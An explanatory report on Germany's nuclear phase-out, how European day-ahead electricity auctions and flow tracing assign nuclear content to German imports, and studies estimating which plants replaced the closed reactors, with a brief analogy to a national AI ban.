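# Germany's nuclear phase-out, imported electricity and the case of a national AI ban

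## What Germany banned and how electricity crosses its borders

Germany's nuclear phase-out (*Atomausstieg*) ended nuclear power generation in the country by law. Successive governments decided it in stages from 2000 on, and it took full effect on 15 April 2023, when the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, stopped producing electricity. Germany still trades electricity with its neighbours, several of which run nuclear plants, France above all, so German homes and factories still use some nuclear electricity. A country that banned a class of artificial intelligence within its borders could end up in a similar position, with its companies buying the banned services from data centres abroad. How similar the two cases are depends on what exactly German law forbids and how electricity crosses borders.

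### The phase-out from 2000 to 2023

Nuclear power was once one of Germany's main sources of electricity. The OECD (2011) counted 17 reactors at 12 sites, which produced 134.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009, or 22.7% of the national supply. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

By then the decision to give up nuclear power was already nine years old. In June 2000 the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder reached an agreement with the companies that ran the reactors. The two sides signed it in June 2001, and parliament wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act in April 2002. The agreement gave each reactor an allowance of electricity to generate from 1 January 2000, rather than a closing date, and a reactor lost its right to operate once it had used up its allowance. According to the annex to the Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, Obrigheim, which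 started up in 1969, received only 8.70 TWh, while Brokdorf, which started up in 1986, received 217.88 TWh, about twenty years of output for a reactor of its size. Operators could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. Two of the oldest, Stade and Obrigheim, closed in 2003 and 2005.

In late 2010 a new coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals under Angela Merkel kept the phase-out in principle but delayed it, giving the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen. The extension lasted only a few months. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the German authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth, Krümmel, was already shut down after a series of faults. Parliament adopted a new amendment on 30 June 2011, and it came into force on 6 August, according to *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the federal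 environment ministry (BMUV). The amendment permanently closed all eight reactors, which had a combined capacity of 8.4 gigawatts (GW), and set fixed closing dates for the other nine. A large reactor has a capacity of slightly more than one gigawatt.

Grafenrheinfeld closed in 2015, Gundremmingen B in 2017 and Philippsburg 2 in 2019. That left six reactors in 2021, which still produced 11.9% of Germany's gross electricity, according to the industry association KernD. Three closed at the end of that year. The other three were due to close on 31 December 2022, but Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and cut gas deliveries to Germany over the summer. In December 2022 parliament let the last three run for another three and a half months, on the condition that they use only the fuel already on site.

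The reactors generated 29.5 TWh in their last twelve months, from April 2022 to April 2023, or 6.3% of net public generation (the electricity that power plants feed into the public grid after covering their own needs). These figures come from *Status Quo* (2024), an analysis by Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute for solar energy. Output had already fallen by more than three quarters since 2009, so the 2023 closure that drew so much attention removed a fairly small remainder.

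### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The Bundesumweltministerium's official English text of the *Atomic Energy Act* (2016) lists the phase-out as the first of the Act's purposes. The others are to protect life, health and property against nuclear hazards, to protect the country's internal and external security, and to let Germany meet its international obligations.

The ban itself rests on two provisions of section 7. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Fragen zur Genehmigung von Atomkraftwerken* (2024), a paper by the parliament's research service, explains how they fit together. Anyone who builds or runs a fixed installation that produces, processes or splits nuclear fuel needs a licence. Since 2002, the authorities may no longer issue such licences for plants that split nuclear fuel to generate electricity commercially, or for plants that reprocess spent fuel.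 This provision stops new reactors. A separate one dealt with the existing reactors by ending, on a set date for each, their right to produce electricity. The rest of each reactor's licence stayed in force, and with it the operator's duties, such as the safe storage of the radioactive material still inside. Dismantling requires a further licence. (Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on new licences would also prevent the restart of a closed plant, which matters for the political debate over a reversal.)

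Members of the opposition party AfD asked the federal government whether a company could get a licence for a reactor that sold steam, heat or hydrogen instead of electricity. The Bundesregierung's reply of May 2026, *Genehmigung zur Errichtung und zu dem Betrieb von Anlagen* (2026), states that the explicit ban covers only power reactors for commercial electricity generation. Any other plant that splits nuclear fuel needs a licence and has to meet the Act's strict safety standard, but the Act does not rule it out in advance. Where electricity is involved, the government interprets the ban broadly and applies it however small the share of electricity in a plant's total output. The ban also covers a reactor that supplies only its owner's factory and feeds nothing into the grid, because the savings raise the owner's profit and so make the generation commercial.

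All of these rules concern installations in Germany, not the electricity itself. A German utility can legally buy power from a French reactor without a nuclear licence, and its customers don't need one to use that power. The phase-out is in this sense a production ban, which forbids making something within the country. Germany has never had a use ban, which would forbid consuming nuclear electricity wherever it was made.

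Even within the nuclear industry, the production ban covers only part of the work. Two German factories still make or prepare fuel for reactors in other countries, and both have recently been expanding or completing their sites.

One is the enrichment plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and the plant's centrifuges raise that share because most reactors need between 3.5% and 5%. The plant's owner, Urenco, belongs to the British and Dutch states and to the German utilities RWE and E.ON, which used to run reactors. The plant's licence allows up to 4.5 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment, a year, according to World Nuclear News' *German uranium oxide storage facility commissioned* (2026). A large reactor needs a little over 100,000 units a year, so the plant could supply more than thirty.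 In October 2026 Urenco opened a storage hall there for up to 59,000 tonnes of uranium oxide, made from the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind. The operating licence has no end date, according to Urenco's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Änderungen Atomgesetz AtG* (Lobbyregister, 2024).

The other factory, at Lingen in Lower Saxony, belongs to the French company Framatome and assembles fuel for customers worldwide. In July 2026 the state's environment ministry allowed it to start making fuel for the VVER-1000, a Soviet-designed reactor. Four of these reactors are running in the EU, in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic. Framatome will make the fuel under licence from a subsidiary of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. World Nuclear News' *Approval for VVER fuel production in Germany* (2026) lists the conditions: Rosatom's staff may enter the factory only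 in rare cases and under supervision, outside experts must audit the software of the Russian-licensed machines, and workers must check every finished fuel rod that arrives from Russia for tampering. The minister responsible, Christian Meyer of the Greens, openly dislikes the project, but his ministry approved it because it found no ground for refusal in the Atomic Energy Act. The federal government had also told the ministry that there was none.

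Framatome then began preparing the factory for production in 2027, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German company prepares production of nuclear fuels for Soviet-designed power plants* (2026). Two environmental groups, BUND and .ausgestrahlt, went to court. *Eilanträge gegen Brennelementfertigungsanlage in Lingen erfolglos* (2026) reports that Lower Saxony's higher administrative court rejected their urgent applications in November. The licence therefore remains usable for now, but the main lawsuit continues. The groups filed their full reasons on 18 November and, according to Matthies's *Brennelementefabrik Lingen* (2026), dispute the state's central claim that it had to grant the permit. Unless the groups win, Germany will keep supplying fuel to foreign reactors while buying some of the electricity that foreign reactors produce.

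### How the day-ahead auction works

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment. Much of the planning for this happens in the day-ahead auction, which the European power exchanges hold jointly every day for the following day. Europe is divided into bidding zones, each with a single wholesale price. Germany and Luxembourg form one zone and France forms another, while countries such as Sweden and Italy have several.

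By noon, producers and buyers submit orders for each quarter-hour of the next day. A producer offers a quantity and the lowest price it would accept, and a buyer names the highest price it would pay. Producers have good reason to ask for roughly what one more megawatt-hour costs them, which for a coal or gas plant is mostly fuel and carbon permits. The plant may stand idle when it could have earned money if they ask for more, or run at a loss if they ask for less. The cost of building the plant does not affect the offer, since the owner bears it whether or not the plant runs.

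The merit order ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive. Wind and solar plants come first because they burn no fuel, followed by nuclear plants and then fossil plants, according to *Is Germany a net importer or net exporter of electricity?*, a page by the Berlin think tank Agora Energiewende. If a zone had no connections to the outside, the auction would accept offers, starting with the cheapest, until they covered demand. The most expensive accepted offer would set the price for every producer whose offer was accepted, including the wind farms. The marginal plant is the one that raises its output when demand rises slightly, and it is usually the cheapest plant with capacity to spare.

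Market coupling extends the same procedure across borders. The grid operators first work out how much electricity the lines between the zones can carry. An algorithm called Euphemia then takes the orders from all zones at once and calculates which combination of trades would bring buyers and sellers the largest total gain without overloading the lines. The result is easiest to picture one step at a time:

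1. The price in one zone is lower than in its neighbour, and the line between them has room.
2. A plant in the cheaper zone produces one more megawatt-hour, and a costlier plant in the dearer zone produces one less.
3. Prices rise in the exporting zone, which has to use more expensive plants, and fall in the importing zone, which can switch its most expensive ones off.
4. This goes on until the two prices meet or the line is full.

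The exchanges publish preliminary results at 12:45 and confirm them at 12:57, according to *Day-ahead Market*, a page by the Slovenian exchange BSP SouthPool. The results consist of each zone's price and net position, the matched trades and the scheduled exchanges between zones, according to *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

A German utility that buys in this auction chooses neither a foreign seller nor a type of power plant. It places an order in the German zone, and the algorithm determines how much of the zone's demand foreign plants will cover. So nobody in Germany has to decide to import nuclear electricity for it to arrive. (Companies can also sign contracts directly with particular producers, and they trade further as the hour of delivery approaches.)

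### A worked example with two zones

The numbers in this example are invented. In one hour, zone A needs 60 GW. It has 30 GW of wind and solar output with no running cost, 25 GW of coal plants that cost €90 per megawatt-hour to run, and 20 GW of gas plants that cost €110. Zone B needs 45 GW. It has 15 GW of hydropower with no running cost, 40 GW of nuclear plants at €15, and 10 GW of gas plants at €100.

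| | No line | 4 GW line | 12 GW line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from B to A | 0 GW | 4 GW | 10 GW |
| Price in A (per MWh) | €110 | €110 | €90 |
| Price in B (per MWh) | €15 | €15 | €90 |
| Nuclear output in B | 30 GW | 34 GW | 40 GW |
| Coal output in A | 25 GW | 25 GW | 20 GW |
| Gas output in A | 5 GW | 1 GW | 0 GW |
| Idle coal and gas capacity in A | 15 GW | 19 GW | 25 GW |

Without a line between the zones, zone A has to run all its coal plants and 5 GW of gas, and the gas plants set the price at €110. Zone B meets its demand with hydro and nuclear power at €15 and has 10 GW of nuclear capacity left over.

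A 4 GW line between A and B immediately runs at full capacity. Nuclear plants in B replace 4 GW of gas generation in A, which saves €95 per megawatt-hour, or €380,000 per hour. Prices in A and B don't change, because A still needs a little gas and B still has spare nuclear capacity. The saving goes to the grid operators, who collect the price difference when the line is full.

If the line can carry 12 GW, only 10 GW flows from B to A. Those imports replace all of A's gas and 5 GW of its coal, and use up B's spare nuclear capacity. The next plant in B would burn gas at €100, which is more expensive than A's coal at €90. Because the line is not full, both zones have the same price, €90. Running costs across the two zones are €850,000 lower than with no line. Consumers in A pay less than before, and consumers in B pay six times as much, which benefits the companies that own B's power plants.

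The 12 GW case also shows that the plants supplying a country's imports can differ from the marginal plant, the one that would make up for a closure. Zone A is importing electricity from a zone where only hydropower and nuclear plants are running. If demand in A rose by 1 GW, a coal plant in A would meet it, because every reactor is already at full output. Coal would also meet a rise in demand in B, which would then export less. Closing a 1 GW reactor in either zone has the same effect as adding 1 GW of demand, so coal would replace its output. In a windier hour, when zone B had spare reactor capacity and the line had room, closing a reactor in A would lead to more nuclear imports instead.

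Electricity flows along every available path, so a trade between France and Germany also loads lines in Belgium and the Netherlands. The capacity available for trade on one border therefore depends on the flows across others. This is why electricity usually flows towards the higher price but does not do so in every hour.

### Importing while plants stand idle

In the example, zone A has the most idle capacity when it imports the most. It could meet all of its demand with its own plants, but it imports because some of them cost more to run than plants in the neighboring zone.

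Germany as a whole also usually imports electricity when producing it at home would cost more, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for electricity and gas. Fraunhofer ISE compared a German load of around 75 GW with around 90 GW of plants that do not depend on the weather, and concluded that the rise in imports after April 2023 was not due to a lack of capacity. The margin is smaller in practice, because some plants are always down for maintenance and others are held in reserve outside the market. Agora Energiewende lists the closure of the last three reactors among the reasons Germany began to import more than it exported. The two accounts are compatible, because Germany kept enough plants to supply itself but lost reactors that had been among the cheapest to run. Without them, there are more hours in which a foreign plant can sell electricity for less than the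 next available German plant.

Gross imports are all the electricity bought from abroad, and net imports are gross imports minus exports. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany imported 76.2 TWh and exported 54.3 TWh in 2025, so its net imports were 21.9 TWh. Gross imports can be much larger than net imports because Germany exports on sunny afternoons and imports on still evenings, and because electricity passes through it on the way to other countries. Electricity that a Danish wind farm sells to Austria, for example, may count as both a German import and a German export. Net imports therefore understate how much Germany relies on foreign plants over the year, while gross imports include some electricity that only passes through. Neither figure shows what share came from nuclear plants.

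## How much nuclear electricity Germany still uses

In 2025 Germany used roughly 14 to 17 TWh of nuclear electricity, or 3% to 4% of its consumption, all of it from reactors abroad. The lower figure comes from the Bundesnetzagentur's accounts of electricity trade. The higher one comes from flow tracing, a calculation that follows physical flows back to the power plants. Any such figure depends on a rule for assigning electricity to plants, because meters on the border lines record how much electricity crosses but not which plant produced it.

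### The regulator's figures for 2025

Germany imported 76.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, and nuclear plants were the largest source, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026). The agency puts the nuclear share at 22.0%, or about 14.3 TWh, ahead of hydropower at 19.8%. The nuclear share fell from 27.5% in 2024, the largest change for any source. Net imports fell from 28.3 TWh to 21.9 TWh.

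The regulator assumes that each import contains the same mix of sources as the exporting country's generation in that hour. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy mix of electricity imports and exports* gives an example from 14 August 2023. Between 5pm and 6pm, Germany imported 1,400 megawatt-hours from Norway, where hydropower made up about 94.4% of generation, so the regulator counted about 1,322 megawatt-hours as hydropower. Because "electricity is not colour-coded", the regulator does not claim to know where it really came from.

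The regulator's figure of 14.3 TWh for nuclear imports is 22.0% of about 65 TWh, not of the full 76.2 TWh imported. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Records for solar and wind offshore* (2026) shows a similar gap for the last quarter of 2025, when nuclear imports of 3.9 TWh made up 22.3% of the mix. That implies a total of about 17.5 TWh, but imports were 19.8 TWh.

The explanation is netting, which *Where do Germany's electricity imports come from?* (Schäfer, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) describes. Companies keep trading after the day-ahead auction, and some buy electricity across a border while others sell across it. If 3 gigawatt-hours come in from the Netherlands and 1 goes out in the same hour, the import total includes all 3, but the energy mix includes only the difference of 2.

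Germany imported 14.3 TWh of nuclear electricity in 2025, but France sold it only 13.7 TWh of electricity in total. Some of the nuclear electricity must therefore have come from other neighbours with reactors, such as Belgium or the Czech Republic. Germany's largest supplier was Denmark, with 19.4 TWh. Because Denmark has no nuclear plants, the Bundesnetzagentur counts none of this electricity as nuclear, even when Denmark is passing on electricity from Sweden, which has several reactors. In spring 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur listed Swiss imports as "unknown" because it could not calculate their mix properly. If it did the same in the annual figures, the 14.3 TWh also exclude electricity from Swiss reactors.

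### Trade in 2026

Germany's net electricity imports fell to 1.25 TWh in the first half of 2026, from 9.6 TWh a year earlier, according to Gandhi (2026), *Public net electricity generation in Germany in the First Half of 2026*. In the first quarter Germany exported 17.9 TWh and imported 15.3 TWh, its first quarter of net exports since the end of 2023 (Bundesnetzagentur, *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*). German wholesale prices had fallen further than those in most neighbouring countries, partly because of more wind. In the second quarter Germany was a net importer again, importing 18.1 TWh and exporting 14.2 TWh (Bundesnetzagentur, *Slight increase in generation and consumption*, 2026).

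Between July and September 2026, Germany exported 16.1 TWh of electricity and imported 14.9 TWh. The conflict in Iran had sharply raised gas prices, and wholesale electricity prices had risen by 52% in Germany and 144% in France. French electricity was now only slightly cheaper than German, and imports from France fell by 37.4% to 2.4 TWh, according to IWR's *Deutschland im dritten Quartal 2026 wieder Netto-Stromexporteur* (2026).

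Nuclear power was still the largest source of imported electricity in the first quarter of 2026, though the amount was slightly lower than a year earlier. In the second quarter nuclear and hydropower had the largest shares, but both were shrinking. The regulator's reports for the two quarters give no percentage for nuclear, so imports from France serve as a rough guide. *Deutschlands Stromexporte legen deutlich zu* (Maksimenko, 2026) puts these at 7.6 TWh in the first nine months, 19.6% less than in the same period of 2025. Germany will therefore probably import less nuclear electricity in 2026 than the 14.3 TWh of the year before.

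Germany's electricity imports and exports are so nearly equal that whether the country is a net importer depends on the data used. Gandhi's figure of 1.25 TWh of net imports for the first half of 2026 is based on scheduled trade. Irrgang (2026), who compiled figures for the industry association BDEW, used physical flows and found net exports of 0.4 TWh.

### Seven ways to count the imports

The regulator starts from scheduled commercial exchanges, which ENTSO-E publishes for every pair of connected zones. Schäfer and colleagues, who work at the University of Freiburg and the grid operator TenneT, explain why these data do not show who bought electricity from whom.

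The day-ahead auction settles only each zone's net position (its exports minus its imports). Suppose that in one hour France and Denmark each export 3 GW, while Germany and the Netherlands each import 3 GW. The French electricity could have gone to Germany and the Danish electricity to the Netherlands, or the other way round, or in any mixture of the two. After the auction, a separate calculation picks one set of exchanges between neighbours that adds up to the net positions. Grid operators need these figures for scheduling, but they do not show who bought electricity from whom.

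Trading later in the day does match individual buyers with individual sellers, but the published data don't show who traded with whom. If a German company buys from a Spanish one, the trading system routes the deal through France, so it appears in the data as two unlinked flows, one from Spain to France and one from France to Germany.

Because the origin of imports can't be determined from the data, Schäfer and colleagues applied seven measures to the same hourly data for 2024. All of them cover the joint bidding zone of Germany and Luxembourg.

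| Measure | What it counts as an import, and from where | Total imports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial flows | Every scheduled inflow, from the neighbour across that border | 77.2 TWh |
| Netted commercial flows | Inflow minus outflow on each border in each hour, from that neighbour | 66.9 TWh |
| Pooled netted flows | The same amount, but with the average mix of all cross-border exports in Europe | 66.9 TWh |
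| Pooled net commercial imports | Inflow minus outflow across all borders together, with the average mix of Europe's net exporters | 43.3 TWh |
| Pooled net physical imports | The same calculation with physical flows | 40.8 TWh |
| Flow tracing of net exports | Net physical imports, traced along the lines to zones that export more than they import | 40.8 TWh |
| Flow tracing with local generation | Physical inflows, after mixing with the generation of each zone on the way | 62.3 TWh |

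Agora Energiewende has published an import mix for 2024 based on all commercial flows, while the Bundesnetzagentur uses netted commercial flows. Both start from the same data, yet their import totals differ by more than 10 TWh. The totals of 43.3 and 40.8 TWh are smaller still because they offset imports on one border against exports on another. (They add up only the hours in which the zone imported on balance, so they are larger than net imports for the whole year.)

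Imports from nuclear plants range from 14.6 to 21.5 TWh across the seven measures. The highest figure is about one and a half times the lowest, a fairly narrow range when total imports nearly double. This is mainly because France borders Germany and is also one of Europe's largest net exporters, so it ranks high whether a measure covers neighbouring countries or the whole continent. Imports from France range from 14.6 to 20.6 TWh.

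Denmark's contribution varies far more, from 0.35 to 18.2 TWh. Denmark often imports electricity from Norway and Sweden while exporting to Germany, and a measure based only on flows across the German-Danish border treats all of these exports as Danish electricity. Pooled net commercial imports include only Denmark's net exports, which are small, and spread them over every importing zone in Europe. Sweden's share rises from 4% of German imports when all commercial flows count to as much as 15% under measures based on net positions. Much of the electricity that one method assigns to Danish wind farms therefore counts as Swedish or Norwegian generation under another. Estimates of wind and solar imports also vary widely, from 7.5 to 22.2 TWh.

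Net positions can be calculated without tracing electricity to its source, and Schäfer and colleagues recommend them for economic analysis. But they too depend on which trades are included. Net inflows were 35.7 TWh in the joint day-ahead auction alone and 43.0 TWh in all day-ahead trade. Most of the difference comes from Germany's trade with Switzerland, which does not take part in the joint auction. In the hour beginning at 8am on 12 December 2024, when there was very little wind or sun, the zone's net imports were 12.4 gigawatt-hours in the joint auction, 15.8 with other day-ahead trade included and 17.7 after trading during the day.

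### Flow tracing with three zones

Meters on the border lines record physical flows, but not how much of the electricity stays in Germany. In 2025 Germany's physical imports were 76.5 TWh, almost the same as its scheduled imports. Burger and Gandhi (2026) point out in *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025* that some of this electricity went straight on to other countries, and that breaking down physical flows by neighbour therefore makes little sense.

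Flow tracing deals with transit by treating each zone as a mixing tank. Electricity from the zone's own plants and from abroad goes in, and everyone who draws on the tank gets the same blend, whether they are consumers in the zone or buyers in the next one. The nuclear share of the blend is

nuclear share = (own nuclear output + nuclear electricity flowing in) ÷ (total own output + all electricity flowing in)

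The nuclear electricity flowing in from a neighbour is the flow across that border multiplied by the neighbour's own nuclear share. This example uses three zones and invented numbers to illustrate the calculation for a single hour.

| | Zone P | Zone Q | Zone R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 40 GW nuclear, 10 GW hydro | 18 GW wind | 48 GW coal |
| Inflow | None | 6 GW from P | 4 GW from P, 8 GW from Q |
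| Outflow | 6 GW to Q, 4 GW to R | 8 GW to R | None |
| Consumption | 40 GW | 16 GW | 60 GW |

Zone R has no reactors. To find out how much nuclear electricity it uses, one starts with the zone that has no inflow and works downstream:

1. Zone P produces 50 GW, of which 40 GW is nuclear, so its nuclear share is 80%.
2. Zone Q receives 6 GW from P, and 80% of that, or 4.8 GW, is nuclear. Together with its own 18 GW of wind, Q has 24 GW in its tank, so its nuclear share is 4.8 ÷ 24, or 20%.
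3. Zone R receives 4 GW directly from P, including 3.2 GW of nuclear electricity. The 8 GW from Q contain another 1.6 GW.
4. R therefore uses 4.8 GW of nuclear electricity, which is 8% of its 60 GW.

On a real grid, electricity can flow in a circle through several zones, so every zone may have inflow, leaving none from which to start the calculation. The zones' shares then depend on one another, so a computer solves the equations for all zones together.

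The regulator's method would give zone R a lower nuclear share. It would treat the 8 GW from Q as pure wind power, because Q's own plants produce nothing else, and count only the 3.2 GW of nuclear electricity that arrive directly from P. Flow tracing of net exports gives a higher share. It assumes that Q first meets its own demand of 16 GW from its 18 GW of wind, which leaves 2 GW to export. The other 6 GW that Q sends to R must then come from P, so R receives 10 GW from P in total, 8 GW of it nuclear. R's nuclear share in the same hour is therefore 5.3%, 8% or 13.3%, depending on the method, even though all three use the same figures for plant output and line flows.

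Zone Q is in much the same position as Denmark. R uses little of the nuclear electricity Q imports if Q keeps it, and a lot if Q passes it all on. Assuming that imports mix with local generation gives an estimate between these extremes. This seems the most suitable rule for estimating what consumers use, since it accounts for transit without giving any user first claim on a particular plant. It is still an assumption about the grid that metering could not confirm.

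### Production and consumption accounts

*Electricity Grid Review 2025*, by the data service Electricity Maps, applies flow tracing to Germany and compares the results with the country's own generation. Schäfer and colleagues followed the service's approach for the version of flow tracing that mixes in local generation. The two columns below correspond to production-based accounting, which assigns a country the electricity its own plants generate, and consumption-based accounting, which assigns it the electricity its people and companies use.

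| Source | Share of German production, 2025 | Share of German consumption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Hydropower | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Wind | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Solar | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Coal | 22.3% | 20.1% |
| Gas | 15.2% | 14.6% |

According to Electricity Maps, Germany consumed 444.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which 3.9%, or about 17 TWh, was nuclear. In 2024 the nuclear share was 4.4%, or nearly 20 TWh. The Bundesnetzagentur reports higher consumption for 2025, at 465.9 TWh, and its figure of 14.3 TWh for nuclear imports would be about 3.1% of that. Both sources show that nuclear imports fell from 2024 to 2025.

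Imported hydropower and nuclear power also make the electricity Germans use somewhat cleaner than the electricity Germany produces. Electricity Maps calculates emissions of 362.5 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour for production and 335.4 grams for consumption.

Production-based accounting is the natural way to check whether Germany complies with its own phase-out, because the Atomic Energy Act bans generation within the country. By that measure, the phase-out is complete. The EU's renewable energy targets also count domestic generation, comparing each member state's renewable output with its total consumption, so whether Germany's imports come from a Norwegian dam or a French reactor doesn't affect its progress toward its target. Someone who objects to relying on nuclear power wherever it is produced would look at consumption instead, and find that Germany has greatly reduced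 its use of nuclear electricity but not ended it.

### Comparison with the last German reactors

Germany's last three reactors produced 29.5 TWh in their final twelve months. Nuclear imports in 2025 were a little under half of that by the regulator's figure (14.3 TWh) and a little under three fifths by flow tracing (17 TWh). Schäfer and colleagues' estimates for 2024 range from half to almost three quarters of that output.

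Foreign reactors have not necessarily replaced half of the lost output, because Germany traded electricity with France long before 2023 and some of today's nuclear imports would have arrived anyway. Germany also exported some of the electricity that its last reactors produced. In 2022, when many French reactors were out of service, Germany had net exports of 26.8 TWh, according to Burger and Gandhi. A proper comparison of nuclear consumption before and after the closures would subtract the exported part of the German output and add the nuclear electricity that Germany was already importing.

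Nuclear power's share of Germany's electricity imports fell by more than five percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 the country's electricity trade came close to balance, although the law had not changed and no reactor had restarted. Wind, gas prices and French electricity prices can all change these figures from year to year. The phase-out may still have affected trade, since Germany might have exported much more in 2026 with three reactors still running.

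Even a perfect method of tracing electricity would not show what the phase-out caused. The plants that supply Germany's imports are not necessarily the ones that raised their output when a reactor closed, as in the earlier example with two zones. Identifying the plants that raised their output requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if the German reactors had kept running.

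## What replaced the closed reactors

Coal, gas and oil plants in Germany replaced about four fifths of the electricity that the country lost by closing reactors between 2011 and 2017, and changes in trade made up for the rest. Trade probably made up for a larger share of the output lost from the last three reactors, nearly half in one model. Most reactors abroad were already running whenever they could, so neither figure means that they generated more to replace the German ones. All of these estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the phase-out, and disagreements about what replaced the reactors are mostly about those assumptions.

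### Leakage and the leakage rate

When a country restricts an activity, some of it may move abroad, which is called leakage. The leakage rate is the increase abroad caused by the restriction, divided by the decrease at home. For example, if Germany closed reactors that produced 50 TWh a year, and foreign reactors produced 10 TWh more a year as a result, the leakage rate for nuclear generation would be 20%.

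Debates about the phase-out often conflate three questions: whether Germany's net imports rose, whether foreign reactors produced more, and whether power plants abroad polluted more. The answers can differ because they depend on which plant replaces the closed reactor's output in a given hour. The table shows the possibilities when a country closes a reactor that was producing 1 GW.

| Plant that makes up for the reactor | Net imports | Nuclear output abroad | Pollution abroad | Leakage rate for nuclear generation |
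|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant at home | No change | No change | No change | 0% |
| Gas plant abroad | Up 1 GW | No change | Rises | 0% |
| Reactor abroad with spare capacity | Up 1 GW | Up 1 GW | No change | 100% |

Germany's net imports rise by the same amount whether a foreign gas plant or a foreign reactor replaces the lost output, so import totals cannot show whether nuclear generation has moved abroad. Schäfer and colleagues found 14.6 to 21.5 TWh of nuclear electricity in Germany's imports for 2024, but this does not settle the question either, because Germany would have imported some of that electricity even without the closures.

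### The closures of 2011 to 2017

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates how the electricity system would have run if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had stayed open. Comparing the years before and after the closures would not show this, because much else changed. Between 2010 and 2017, output from wind, solar and hydro plants rose from 60.6 to 157.1 TWh, and the running cost of German hard coal plants fell from about $65 to $42 per megawatt-hour.

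The three economists used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on roughly 4.5 million observations from hourly output data for individual plants, which exist only from 2015 on. The model uses demand, weather, fuel costs and the capacity of competing plants to predict how much electricity each coal, gas or oil plant will generate. It treats each border connection as another plant, with positive output when Germany imports electricity and negative output when it exports.

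They then made two sets of predictions for the whole period from 2010 to 2017. The first used actual conditions. The second assumed that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity on average, and subtracted this output from the demand on the other plants. The difference between the two is the estimated effect of the phase-out. The table gives annual averages from March 2011 to the end of 2017.

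| Source | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference | Share of lost nuclear output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 TWh | 139.4 TWh | −53.2 TWh | |
| Hard coal | 118.3 TWh | 89.8 TWh | +28.5 TWh | 54% |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 TWh | 154.3 TWh | +6.1 TWh | 11% |
| Gas | 39.8 TWh | 31.6 TWh | +8.3 TWh | 16% |
| Oil | 11.1 TWh | 10.7 TWh | +0.4 TWh | 1% |
| Net imports | −17.2 TWh | −27.4 TWh | +10.2 TWh | 19% |
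| Renewables and others | 175.8 TWh | 175.8 TWh | 0 (assumed) | 0% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding and because the two sets of predictions do not balance exactly.)

The model is better at annual totals than at single hours. In tests on data the researchers had held back, it explained 61% of the hourly variation in how hard plants ran and 93% of the variation in their annual averages. The method yields no standard errors, so the 10.2 TWh estimate has no conventional margin of error. A simpler comparison of the twelve months before March 2011 with the twelve months after, at equal levels of demand net of renewables, also showed that hard coal, lignite and gas plants filled most of the gap.

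Germany was a net exporter throughout, so both net import figures in the table are negative. With its reactors, Germany would have sold 27.4 TWh a year more than it bought, and without them it sold 17.2 TWh more. The rise in net imports is the difference, 10.2 TWh. Germany's neighbours had to replace that electricity, so plants outside Germany produced about that much more, just as they would have if Germany had bought it from them. Trade had already shifted by spring 2011. *Atomstrom aus Frankreich?* (Matthes, Harthan and Loreck, 2011), a study for the environmental group WWF, found that within weeks of the first closures imports had risen by about 2 GW and exports had fallen by about 4 GW.

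Germany's electricity export surplus grew from 3.5 TWh in 2010 to 33.5 TWh in 2017 as new wind and solar plants came online. It would have grown more without the phase-out.

Dividing 10.2 by 53.2 gives a leakage rate of 19% for electricity generation of all kinds. This is also a rough upper limit on the leakage rate for nuclear generation. Foreign reactors could have replaced a larger share of the lost output only if other plants abroad had cut their output at the same time, and the closures gave the operators of those plants no reason to do so.

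The study largely leaves out what happened in neighbouring countries. To value trade, Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the phase-out did not change prices there. They think it probably raised them, which would make the true cost of the lost exports and added imports higher than they calculated. They also counted emissions only from plants in Germany. They estimated the added imports but did not identify the foreign plants that produced the extra electricity.

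The working paper put the net cost of the phase-out at $12.2 billion a year. About $8.7 billion of this came from some 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution, mostly from hard coal plants. A second method, based on readings from pollution monitors, gave fewer than 500 deaths. The version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 has lower estimates of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly due to air pollution. Deschenes (2022) adds in *Out of phase* that the published analysis runs to 2019 and that the shift to coal and net imports lasted throughout. The team concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, though this conclusion depends on how one values a rare disaster.

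### The dispute over the counterfactual

Loreck, Hermann and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of Germany's nuclear phase-out on electricity imports and exports*, concluded that in 2011 growth in renewables replaced two thirds of the lost nuclear output and a smaller export surplus replaced one third. Their figures leave no share for coal and gas, which supplied about four fifths of the replacement according to Jarvis and colleagues.

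Loreck and colleagues compared 2011 with 2010 to see what rose as nuclear output fell, while Jarvis and colleagues compared the actual system with a hypothetical one that had the same wind and solar plants but more reactors. If renewables would have grown anyway, keeping the reactors would have meant that new wind farms pushed coal plants out of the market. Closing the reactors allowed those coal plants to keep running, even though coal output may not have risen from one year to the next.

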